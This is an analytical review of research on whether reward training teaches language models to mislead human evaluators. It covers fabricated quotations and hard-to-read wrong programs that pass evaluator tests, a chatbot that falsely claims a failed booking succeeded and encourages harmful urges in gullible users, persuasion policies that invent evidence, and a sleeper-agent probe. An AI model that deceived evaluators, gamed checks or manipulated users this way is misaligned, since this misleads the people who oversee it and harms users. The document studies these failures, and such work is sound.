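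Another question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both policies wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money. The initial policy gave a loose argument about subscriptions. The trained policy quoted a study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, with estimates that open access would add \$1.7 billion a year to the British economy and \$16 billion to the American one. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

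The study behind these statistics exists, although the researchers present them as fabricated. Houghton and Sheehan (2006), in *The Economic Impact of Enhanced Access to Research Findings*, estimated the benefits of open access using the assumptions that the policy quoted, a 50% return on research spending and a 5% improvement in access. The quotation may therefore be real evidence that doesn't support the conclusion, since a gain to a national economy isn't a gain to publishers. It would still have misled the evaluator, but confirming that the source exists would not have exposed the error.

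The trained policy also quoted misleading passages from the text. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots (the correct answer) or aliens. To argue that they were aliens, the initial policy quoted an irrelevant remark about how happy everyone was, while the trained policy quoted a line in which the Belphins claim to come from beyond the stars. An evaluator who looked up that line would have found apparent support for the wrong answer, and would have needed longer to read enough of the story to discover that the claim was false.

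Other arguments became more convincing by becoming consistent. On a question about an author's view of a study of librarians, the initial policy argued for both options in turn, and the evaluator answered "not sure". The trained policy argued only for the wrong option, and the evaluator agreed. The human evaluation counted "not sure" as disapproval, so part of the rise in false positives may come from evaluators who would otherwise have been unsure about a wrong answer rather than rejected it.

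Some arguments contained a fallacy that looked like a chain of reasoning. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, the trained policy wrote that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free, and so use "green" open access. It then wrote that full open-access journals also let authors pay, and so use "gold". The same practice can't make one journal green and the other gold. The evaluator found the logic reasonable and gave 75% confidence, adding that the two terms needed definitions. The initial policy had claimed that hybrid journals mix green and gold, and an evaluator pointed out that this wouldn't distinguish them from full ones.

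These cases illustrate the mechanisms but don't measure how common each one was. In all of them, the evaluator had the passage and could in principle have checked the answer. But in three minutes, a person reading at an ordinary pace gets through only about 750 words, a fraction of a typical QuALITY passage, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument they were given.

### How wrong programs passed review

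Several of the trained policy's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, usually three to five, while the initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one problem, a driver has winter tires that last a limited number of days, and the program receives a temperature forecast. The trained policy's program counted the days below zero, divided by the number of days the tires last, and rounded up, without considering when the cold days fell. It passed three tests written by the evaluator, including one that the initial policy's program failed. It passed 44.7% of the full APPS tests, compared with 34.2% for the initial policy's program.

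Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler possible explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and evaluators also tend to write simple tests, so a policy could do well on both kinds of test without representing anything about its evaluators.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces of code that let a reader check one step at a time. Their cyclomatic complexity was higher, meaning they had more independent paths through the code. Each condition or loop adds one such path.

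For example, one problem asked whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points, with each point on exactly one line and at least one point on each line. The initial policy's program had a complexity of 6, counting each condition and loop once. The evaluator saw from the code that it overlooked a case and rejected it. The trained policy's program had a complexity of 12. The evaluator tested this program instead of reading it, and accepted it after it passed all three tests they wrote. The accepted program passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests, while the rejected one passed 58.1%.

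A different test would have revealed a flaw in the accepted program, which always answers yes when there are exactly three points. Points with heights of 1, 2 and 3 lie on a single line, so any line through two of them also passes through the third. That leaves no point for the other line, so the correct answer is no. The evaluator had the skill and the tools to find the flaw but didn't try that case.

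Evaluators also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In a puzzle about shuffled cups, the initial policy's program found an item in a list and then used the next position, which fails if the item is last. Evaluators noticed this quickly. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed both tests the evaluator wrote.

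This shortcut can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a problem about a ticket seller giving change, the researchers report that evaluators rejected the initial program because it could look up a position before the start of a list and crash. In Python, position −1 is the last item, so the program would have kept running and compared the wrong customers. The program was still incorrect, so the rejection counted as a success. If evaluators caught many of the initial policy's errors through such clues, a policy could raise the false positive rate just by no longer producing the clues, without learning a new way to mislead.

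### Checks on outliers, effort and the reward

A few gullible evaluators could have produced the rise in error, so the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two policies. It was higher on the trained policy for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setup, 76% in the general one, and 90% in programming. They then tested whether the average increase differed from zero and got p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest, since it depends on ten people and its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests also account only for variation among evaluators, so they don't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally misleading policy.

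Laziness is an unlikely explanation, since evaluators didn't appear to put less effort into the trained policy's outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy and 540 on the initial one, and they wrote slightly more tests with greater variety. But they were already at or near the time limit with the initial policy, so they couldn't have spent much longer on the trained policy's outputs even if those needed it. Some of the measured effect may disappear if evaluators have more time.

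After RLHF, readers marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Programmers also marked more wrong programs as correct, but mostly with 75% confidence, even though the pay scheme rewarded certainty. The researchers suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

The most informative check replaced the training reward with the true reward. A reading policy earned reward only for choosing the correct option, and a programming policy only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators judged outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the original rewards. Evaluators of programs became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

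Both versions used reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests that the original rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing. This inference is fairly direct for programming, where the main difference was whether a program had to pass two tests or all of them. The reading result has another explanation. The true reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often found the policy's arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". That version therefore changed both the accuracy of the reward and whether persuasive writing could raise it. A cleaner comparison would have also rewarded good arguments, but only when they supported the correct option.

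Wen and colleagues also treat the rise in correctness as evidence that their RLHF code worked. The rise shows that the code could improve a policy when the reward was accurate, but not that the original rewards were typical of the ones developers use.

### Unintended sophistry and the failed probe

The researchers call the effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. They contrast it with "I-Sophistry", or intended sophistry, in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading through malicious prompts, specially chosen training data or a reward designed for the purpose. Most earlier work on misleading AI studied the intended kind, so sceptics could still argue that models wouldn't become misleading under ordinary training.

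Both terms refer to the developer's intention, not the policy's. A policy could show unintended sophistry whether it deliberately deceives its evaluators or has no representation of them. The label also depends on what counts as ordinary training, so a critic can accept all of the study's results and still dispute that the sophistry was unintended.

The distinction matters in practice because researchers often test methods for detecting misleading outputs on models they have deliberately corrupted. Wen and colleagues tested whether success on such a model carries over to theirs. They started with a 2024 method by MacDiarmid and colleagues for detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a particular trigger appears. The method had reached an AUC of 99.3% on a sleeper agent that wrote flawed programs.

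The method is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations instead of its output. It is built from two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is helpful and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other gives a direction inside the model. The probe then measures how far the activations for a new program point in that direction to estimate whether the program is flawed.

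To give the method a better chance, the researchers added a small neural network on top and searched over its settings and the model's layers. Even with the best settings they found, the probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy's programs, although it worked well on the sleeper agent.

A likely reason is that a sleeper agent has to represent whether its trigger is present, since that determines whether it writes a flawed program, and a probe can detect this representation. The RLHF policy had no trigger and may have written its wrong programs in the same way as its right ones, with no internal state corresponding to the error. The result doesn't prove this, because a probe can miss information that a model does represent. But it does show that a detector's score on deliberately planted flaws can be a poor guide to its performance on flaws that come from training.

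The paper also warns that developers, who often check a model by reading a few of its outputs, are as easy to mislead as other evaluators. Public chatbot rankings may be even more vulnerable, since they use feedback from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on each comparison. Higher approval from these users could reflect better answers, more convincing errors, or both.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving algorithmic programming problems. They expect the findings to extend to open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, because human weaknesses affect the reward and the evaluation there too, but they didn't test this. They also didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so the study doesn't show how much expertise would protect against the effect. Evaluators judged only whether each output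 was correct. They might have been harder to mislead if they had given more detailed feedback, such as comments on individual steps of an argument.

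## The dispute over what the human study shows

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally set out to extend the human study by testing whether feedback from an AI judge would have the same effect as feedback from people. They started by rerunning the reading experiment with the original code. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy chose a single letter on about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the initial policy they released with their code answered B 88.5% of the time.

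A policy that always answers B isn't using the story to choose. If A and B are correct equally often, it is right half the time and has to argue for a false answer the other half. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll looked for the cause and found that the code gave the policy only the beginning of each story and the reward model none of it. They contacted the study's first author in late 2024 and again in June 2025, then posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* on December 1, 2025. A nearly identical version appears in the ICLR 2026 programme.

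### What the reward model and the policy could see

In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. The researchers had also fitted the task-specific reward model without the story. The general reward model had learned from chatbot comparisons unrelated to these stories.

Such a reward model can't check a quotation. If the policy argues that the Belphins are aliens and quotes a line in support, the argument gets the same score whether the line is in the story or the policy made it up. Chandna and colleagues expect a reward model like this to favour whatever sounds plausible. It might still favour correct answers slightly, since they often have better evidence to quote, but only if the policy can see that evidence.

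The policy usually couldn't see it. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code limited the text to 482, so the policy saw at most the first tenth of a typical story. Some shortening was unavoidable because the policy was a version of Meta's Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but that is still 8.5 times as many as the code allowed.

To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened story was enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o rated it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. To check its competence, they also had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right 95% and 92% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o could do the reading task,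 but not that it was equally good at judging whether a text was sufficient.

If these estimates are right, a policy that answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the rest would reach about 56% accuracy on the training questions and 57% on the validation questions, compared with 50% from guessing alone. Partial clues could raise those figures a little, since GPT-4o was asked about certainty. Even so, the finding that RLHF barely improved correctness on the reading task is weak evidence about RLHF, because the policy had little room to improve.

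The critique doesn't discuss the control experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. Correctness rose there, and the false positive rate grew much less. If the control used the same shortened stories, missing information alone doesn't make a policy misleading, and the reward also has to favour arguments that sound right, as a reward model without the story would.

In the programming task, the code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues tested how often this happened by adding a marker to the end of every description and checking whether it survived. They put the share of shortened descriptions at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed analysis. The missing text could include requirements that a correct program must meet.

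The policy's own programs also had a limit of 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could have encouraged dense code, since a program cut off at the limit would probably fail its tests. They also suggest that a policy given only part of the problem might add extra branches to cover requirements that could be in the missing part. Both effects would make programs harder for a person to read and could explain the drop in helper functions and the rise in complexity, but they didn't test this. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues accounted for most of the effect in programming.

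### What happened when the critics changed the setup

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read 128,000 tokens and has 8 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, instead of answering first and justifying its answer afterward.

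Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy's answers became fairly evenly split between A and B. The training reward now rose along with accuracy.

Since all three changes came at once, any of them could have been responsible. Chandna and colleagues did another run with the new model and prompts, but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. The table lists the possible combinations.

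| | Original model and prompts | Newer model and changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened story for the policy, none for the reward model | Accuracy fell slightly | Accuracy stayed near 50% |
| Full story for both | Not run | Accuracy rose to about 70% |

The right-hand column shows that access to the story greatly affected accuracy, because nothing else changed between those two runs. This result supports the claim that the original policy failed to improve largely because it lacked information.

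The critics define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in the true reward. In the top row, they restored the missing-information problem with the newer model, and the hacking did not return. Missing information was therefore not enough to cause the hacking in the original training curves, although the critics write that it was entirely responsible. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

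It could still have been necessary. Testing that would require the combination in the lower left of the table, but most of these stories are too long for Llama 2. Chandna and colleagues make the plausible prediction that even Llama 2 would probably have stopped hacking if it could have read the whole story, arguing that it would have had so much to gain from answering correctly.

The same run is also a problem for Wen and colleagues, because if a weakly informed reward model reliably teaches a policy to mislead, the newer model should have shown the effect too. Chandna and colleagues point out that if the change of model made the difference, the effect may not carry over from one model to another. If the prompts did, making them a little more realistic may be enough to remove the effect.

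The change in prompts may not have been so small, however. The new prompts told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Fabricated quotations were one of the main ways the original policy misled readers. If the checker also ran when the story was withheld, its marks would have given the reward model some information about the text. Chandna and colleagues did not test the prompts separately from the model, so the size of the prompts' effect is unknown.

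Treating a fall in accuracy as the sign of hacking is also problematic. Accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50% in the original setup and stayed near 50% in the later run with the shortened story. The difference between "hacking" and "no hacking" is then only a couple of percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of about three points for an accuracy near 50% measured on 250 questions, the human study's sample size.

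The human study found that a policy can become more misleading without becoming less accurate. According to the critics' notes on their curves, the training reward rose in their runs, including the one in which accuracy stayed near chance. Reward would rise while accuracy stayed flat if the arguments were getting more convincing but the answers were not getting better. It could also rise for a harmless reason, such as better formatting. Someone would have to show the arguments to people to find out which explanation is right.

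### What remains untested

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation for any of their policies. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so removing the first problem should remove the second. Any misleading habit that training reinforces must be associated with higher reward, but it need not lower accuracy. A training run could therefore pass their test and still produce the habit.

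Even the run that reached 72% accuracy left 28 of every 100 answers wrong. If evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterward, as they did in the original study with this reward model, the number of wrong answers they accepted per 100 answers would fall from about 24 to about 20. Users would be better off overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch. The rerun shows that accuracy rose, but not whether the remaining errors became more convincing.

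The critics also did not rerun the task-specific version of the reading experiment. They see no reason it would not have the same problems, since its reward model was not given the story at either stage. For programming, they did not repeat the training, but they checked that the initial policy they downloaded solved about 35% of the programming problems, similar to the original figure.

The main obstacle was their academic computing budget, which allowed only one run at a time. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight A100 processors. The ICLR version of the critique adds no runs, but it says more firmly that the flaws in the code are enough to threaten the study's conclusions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the human evaluation with corrected inputs.

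### The original researchers' reply

The December 2025 version of *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* includes a reply from the original researchers. They stand by the claim that their policies showed unintended sophistry, and give two arguments that the setup was realistic.

The researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They add that judges in earlier research on debate, which used the same collection of stories, also couldn't read the whole text.

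Evaluators are often in this position, including the study's own readers, who had a three-minute limit. But a hurried reader can still look up a quotation or skim the relevant scene, which a reward model without the text can't do. The judges in the debate research also lacked the text, but they had help that the reward model didn't. Some of them heard arguments from both sides, and a tool checked whether quotations came from the story.

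This defence also applies only to the reward, so it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which would normally have the document it was answering questions about. The defence fits the general reward model less well, because that model imitated chatbot users judging answers to their own prompts, not hurried readers of long stories.

In response to criticism of the shortened stories, the researchers point out that popular reinforcement learning software, including the trlx library they used, often cuts long inputs. They say that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but that many other developers can't.

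This makes it believable that a developer could make the same mistake by accident, but it doesn't make the results typical of competent practice. A developer who tracked accuracy would see that the policy was doing no better than chance and would probably look for a fault, while one who tracked only approval might not look, because approval was rising. The study could therefore be a realistic warning about a badly monitored training run, a narrower claim than one about RLHF in general.

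The two sides also disagree about intent. Chandna and colleagues think the setup is closer to intended sophistry because it pushed the policy so strongly toward persuasion. The original researchers reply that they never prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive anyone, and never explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since almost every practical reward has weaknesses. They also argue that misleading people takes more than exploiting the reward model's flaws, because human evaluators have different weaknesses.

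The researchers have the better argument about the literal meaning of "intended", since nobody involved seems to have wanted a misleading policy. But the reply also calls the study a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers give a flaw in order to study its effects, and says that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. In the paper, however, Wen and colleagues contrast their work with research that "uses brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and say that their own effect emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". If the flaws were deliberate, that contrast is much weaker than the paper suggests.

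Readers of the paper would also have had trouble finding this out. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information, which is slightly too strong. An appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the options, and the answer with its argument. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both entries as shorthand.

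### What each experiment can still support

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in systems that developers optimized for user feedback. They doubt that the human study shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where developers usually rely on hired annotators. They think the risk is plausible for future models, but that the study probably exaggerates its size.

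The flaws in training don't invalidate the human verdicts. Evaluators had the full text of the story, judged real outputs, and accepted more of the wrong ones after the policy was trained, whatever caused the policy to write them. The dispute does affect how far those verdicts generalize to other training runs.

The reading experiment with the general reward model has been weakened the most, because it is the one the critics reran. It still shows that a policy trained against a reward model with no access to the evidence can become more persuasive to people who do have access, at least when they are short of time. This is useful to know, since one might have expected such tricks to fail once people could open the text. But the large rise in the false positive rate is not a reasonable estimate of the effect of RLHF on a policy that can read its documents. The result may also depend on the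 older model or its prompts.

Nobody has rerun the reading experiment that used the task-specific reward model, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen with the full story. Its reward model was at least trained on verdicts about the kind of argument the policy would write. People reached those verdicts without a time limit, but the reward model had to predict them from the arguments alone. The experiment is most relevant to cases where a developer trains on judgements about sources that the reward model can't consult, such as a confidential file or a long report. It can't show that training makes a policy misleading when both the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

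The programming experiment survives the critique best. Its training reward came from running each program on two tests, so it depended on what the program did rather than how convincing it looked. Wen and colleagues also found that this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The true reward had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts. The training reward therefore seems to have captured much of how people judged the programs, including some of their mistakes. The paper reports no similar check for the reading task.

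The shortened descriptions are also less likely to explain the result here. If missing text explained the whole 18.3-point rise in the false positive rate, and affected only the 35% of problems whose descriptions the code had cut, the rate on those problems would have had to rise by about 52 points, to around 82%. The necessary rise would be smaller if these problems made up more than 35% of the ones that both policies got wrong, as they probably did. Training on incomplete descriptions could also have changed how the policy wrote programs for complete ones, and the limit on program length applied to every problem.

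Recalculating the false positive rate only for problems whose full descriptions fit within the limit would test part of this without hiring anyone. The study compared about 100 problems that both policies got wrong, so perhaps 65 would remain. The standard error of the change would then be roughly eight points, so a rise of 18 points would be distinguishable from chance, though not by much. If the rise disappeared, the missing text would become a much more likely cause. If it persisted, the limit on program length would still need a separate test, such as a new training run that allowed longer programs.

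## Other evidence from persuasion, user feedback and code

Wen and colleagues trained a policy for approval, independently checked whether its outputs were correct, and had people judge them. Few experiments do all three, and other research usually does only one or two. A study is direct evidence that optimization produces unrecognized exploits if someone optimized the policy against the evaluator, true quality did not improve, and the evaluator failed to notice. A study that meets only the last condition shows that the evaluator has a weakness, which a policy might or might not learn to exploit.

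### Training on user feedback

Micah Carroll, one of the three critics of the human study, had earlier co-led an experiment on policies that learn from user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Their training method needs only individual ratings, not comparisons between two answers. After each round of training, the updated chatbot talked to more simulated users, and their ratings were used to train it in the next round.

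In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking if the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

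In this setting, the answer to all three questions is yes. The ratings drove the training, the chatbot became less honest, and the user approved because the evidence was out of view. More time or expertise wouldn't help a user who sees only the chat. A real traveller would discover the lie when the airline had no record of them, but by then their rating would already be in the training data.

In another setting, users tell the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some of them rate answers that encourage it highly. Unlike the traveller, these users aren't wrong about a fact. Whether the encouragement counts as an exploit depends on the standard for true reward, and a better-informed evaluator would presumably condemn it.

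Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of "gameable" users, their term for users who rewarded encouragement. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see two gameable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$).

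Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often missed the change too. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and sometimes better. The researchers also used an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. This is what one would expect if training removes the failures an evaluator notices and leaves the rest.

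The experiment's main weakness is that all the ratings were simulated. It shows what a chatbot learns if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers argue only that the simulated ratings are plausible for certain minorities of users.

### Training for persuasive effect

Williams and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for pleasing its users. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, reported what happened when they rewarded policies for changing a listener's mind. Their main task used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The policy played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of evidence. Another language model played the juror, who saw a summary of the case and the prosecutor's arguments but not the list. After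 each of three rounds, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for following the required format. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest, but nothing in the reward depended on it.

The researchers trained policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 others. One version of the juror was stubborn and began with a 10% probability of guilt, so the largest possible increase was 90 percentage points. Before training, the smaller policy raised the stubborn juror's probability by 49 points on average and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86. Over the same period, the number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more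 than six. The researchers also tracked how many of 11 misaligned strategies a policy used in each trial, including misrepresenting evidence, making threats and dictating the juror's conclusion. The average rose by more than 25%.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and mentioned the lack of a confession. The policy then presented a handwritten confession and footage from a surveillance camera in a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and the latest trials in the collection date from 1913, long before such cameras existed.

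By design, the juror had little chance of rejecting such claims, because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The same model also audited the transcripts for fabrications. As auditor, it could see the evidence list, and it recognized the invented confession as an exploit that it had missed as juror.

The juror's trust may also explain why the fabrications became cruder during training. When the researchers asked the policies whether fabricated claims from different stages of training were true, claims from later stages were easier to identify as false. Because the juror was instructed to believe the policy, the policy had no incentive to make its fabrications subtle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training makes fabrications harder to find, which would require an evaluator that catches some of them.

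Some of the fabrications may have been honest mistakes. As training went on, the policies became worse at identifying any given set of false claims, and they did even worse when asked in the middle of their own prosecution. But ignorance wasn't the whole problem, because when the researchers added training in spotting fabrications, the policies became almost perfect at it and still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

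All these counts depend on the AI auditor. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them. None of those transcripts came from a policy trained on the juror's belief alone, the condition that produced the large increase. An increase from one fabrication to six is probably too big for auditing errors to explain, especially since the later ones were so crude.

Wei and colleagues then told the policies which strategies were forbidden and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one the auditor found. This cut misaligned strategies by 55% to 57%. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distorted or invented evidence was harder to remove. Persuasive effect rose by only about a quarter during this training. Such a penalty also rewards policies for evading the auditor, so part of the drop could come from strategies the auditor no longer recognizes. The high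 agreement in the human review, which included transcripts from penalized policies, is evidence against this explanation, but the sample was small.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, optimized chatbots to persuade real people. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations about political issues to predict how far each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot used best-of-$n$ sampling, drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

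The selected replies also contained about one more factual claim per conversation. The researchers report that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. These results answer the first two questions with real participants. However, the study mainly measured changes of opinion, so it doesn't show whether participants noticed the inaccurate claims.

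### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg also led later experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that bear on that last point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

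The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place, but it still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply.

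A fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, while talking to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

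Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

So the evaluators had a weakness, but nobody trained the AI systems on these participants. The researchers instead told the systems to provide information, which had worked best in earlier research. Persuasion also didn't require unusual inaccuracy, since some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

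When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about political opinion but less so about training, because a developer who collects ratings right after a conversation does so when the effect is strongest.

### Why a changed opinion is not an approved error

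Results on persuasion can't show whether true quality fell unless the researchers also measure something like factual accuracy. Someone who changes their mind about a policy proposal may have learned something true and relevant, and informed people can still disagree about the proposal. Code is easier to judge because a program that fails its specification is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it.

The two tasks also differed in their instructions and incentives. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge whether each output was correct and earned more for a right verdict. Participants in the persuasion experiments weren't asked to check anything and earned nothing for catching a false claim. They might have caught more false claims if asked to look for them.

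An average shift of opinion is also hard to convert into a number of approved errors. Suppose evaluators approve an answer when they are more than 50% confident in it, and a persuasive argument adds 14 percentage points to their confidence. If they start with 30% confidence in every wrong answer, their confidence rises to 44% and they approve none. If they start at 45%, it rises to 59% and they approve them all. The same shift can therefore have no effect on the false positive rate or raise it from 0% to 100%.

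How well evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones also depends on the arguments for right answers. If those arguments raise evaluators' confidence by 20 points while arguments for wrong answers raise it by 14, evaluators become more confident in both, but the gap between right and wrong grows. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims in conversations about policy were about equally associated with persuasive effect. This is a correlation, but it suggests that truth may give an argument little advantage. Researchers could test this directly by assigning persuaders to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions with known answers, and comparing how far each kind of argument moves people.

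### Code that passes its tests

Code has a clearer standard of quality, and tests are often its first evaluator. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch for each one, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes the developers' tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some patches that passed were still incorrect. Of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. In other cases, vague bug reports misled the AI systems.

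Scores were also too high because the benchmark left out test files that the developers hadn't modified when they made their own fix. Counting those tests exposed more failures. Such failures are easy to catch by running the existing tests. A wrong patch that passes all of them is harder to catch, because someone has to inspect it or think of a new test.

These patches are unrecognized exploits if the test suite is the evaluator and passing it earned a reward. A person who relies on the tests will also accept them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. But the SWE-bench findings concern finished patches, so they don't show whether training made such errors more common.

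In their 2026 studies of coding agents, Cole and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues also counted bad code that passed the visible checks. Neither group measured how often experts find faults in code that an AI reviewer has approved, a figure that anyone relying on AI review would need.

### Evaluators who defend a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, examined how firmly people hold the preferences used to train reward models. Fifty participants chose the better response from each of several pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

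One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page instead showed one describing Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Across the experiment, explanations for undetected switches were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

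The page didn't show the other response, so participants had to catch the switch from memory. Some may also have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the switching. The 91% is not an error rate for RLHF data, because a normal system would record the original choice. But the result does make evaluators' justifications a weaker safeguard, because people can write a sensible justification for a verdict they never gave.

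Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the original choices may have been hard to decide.

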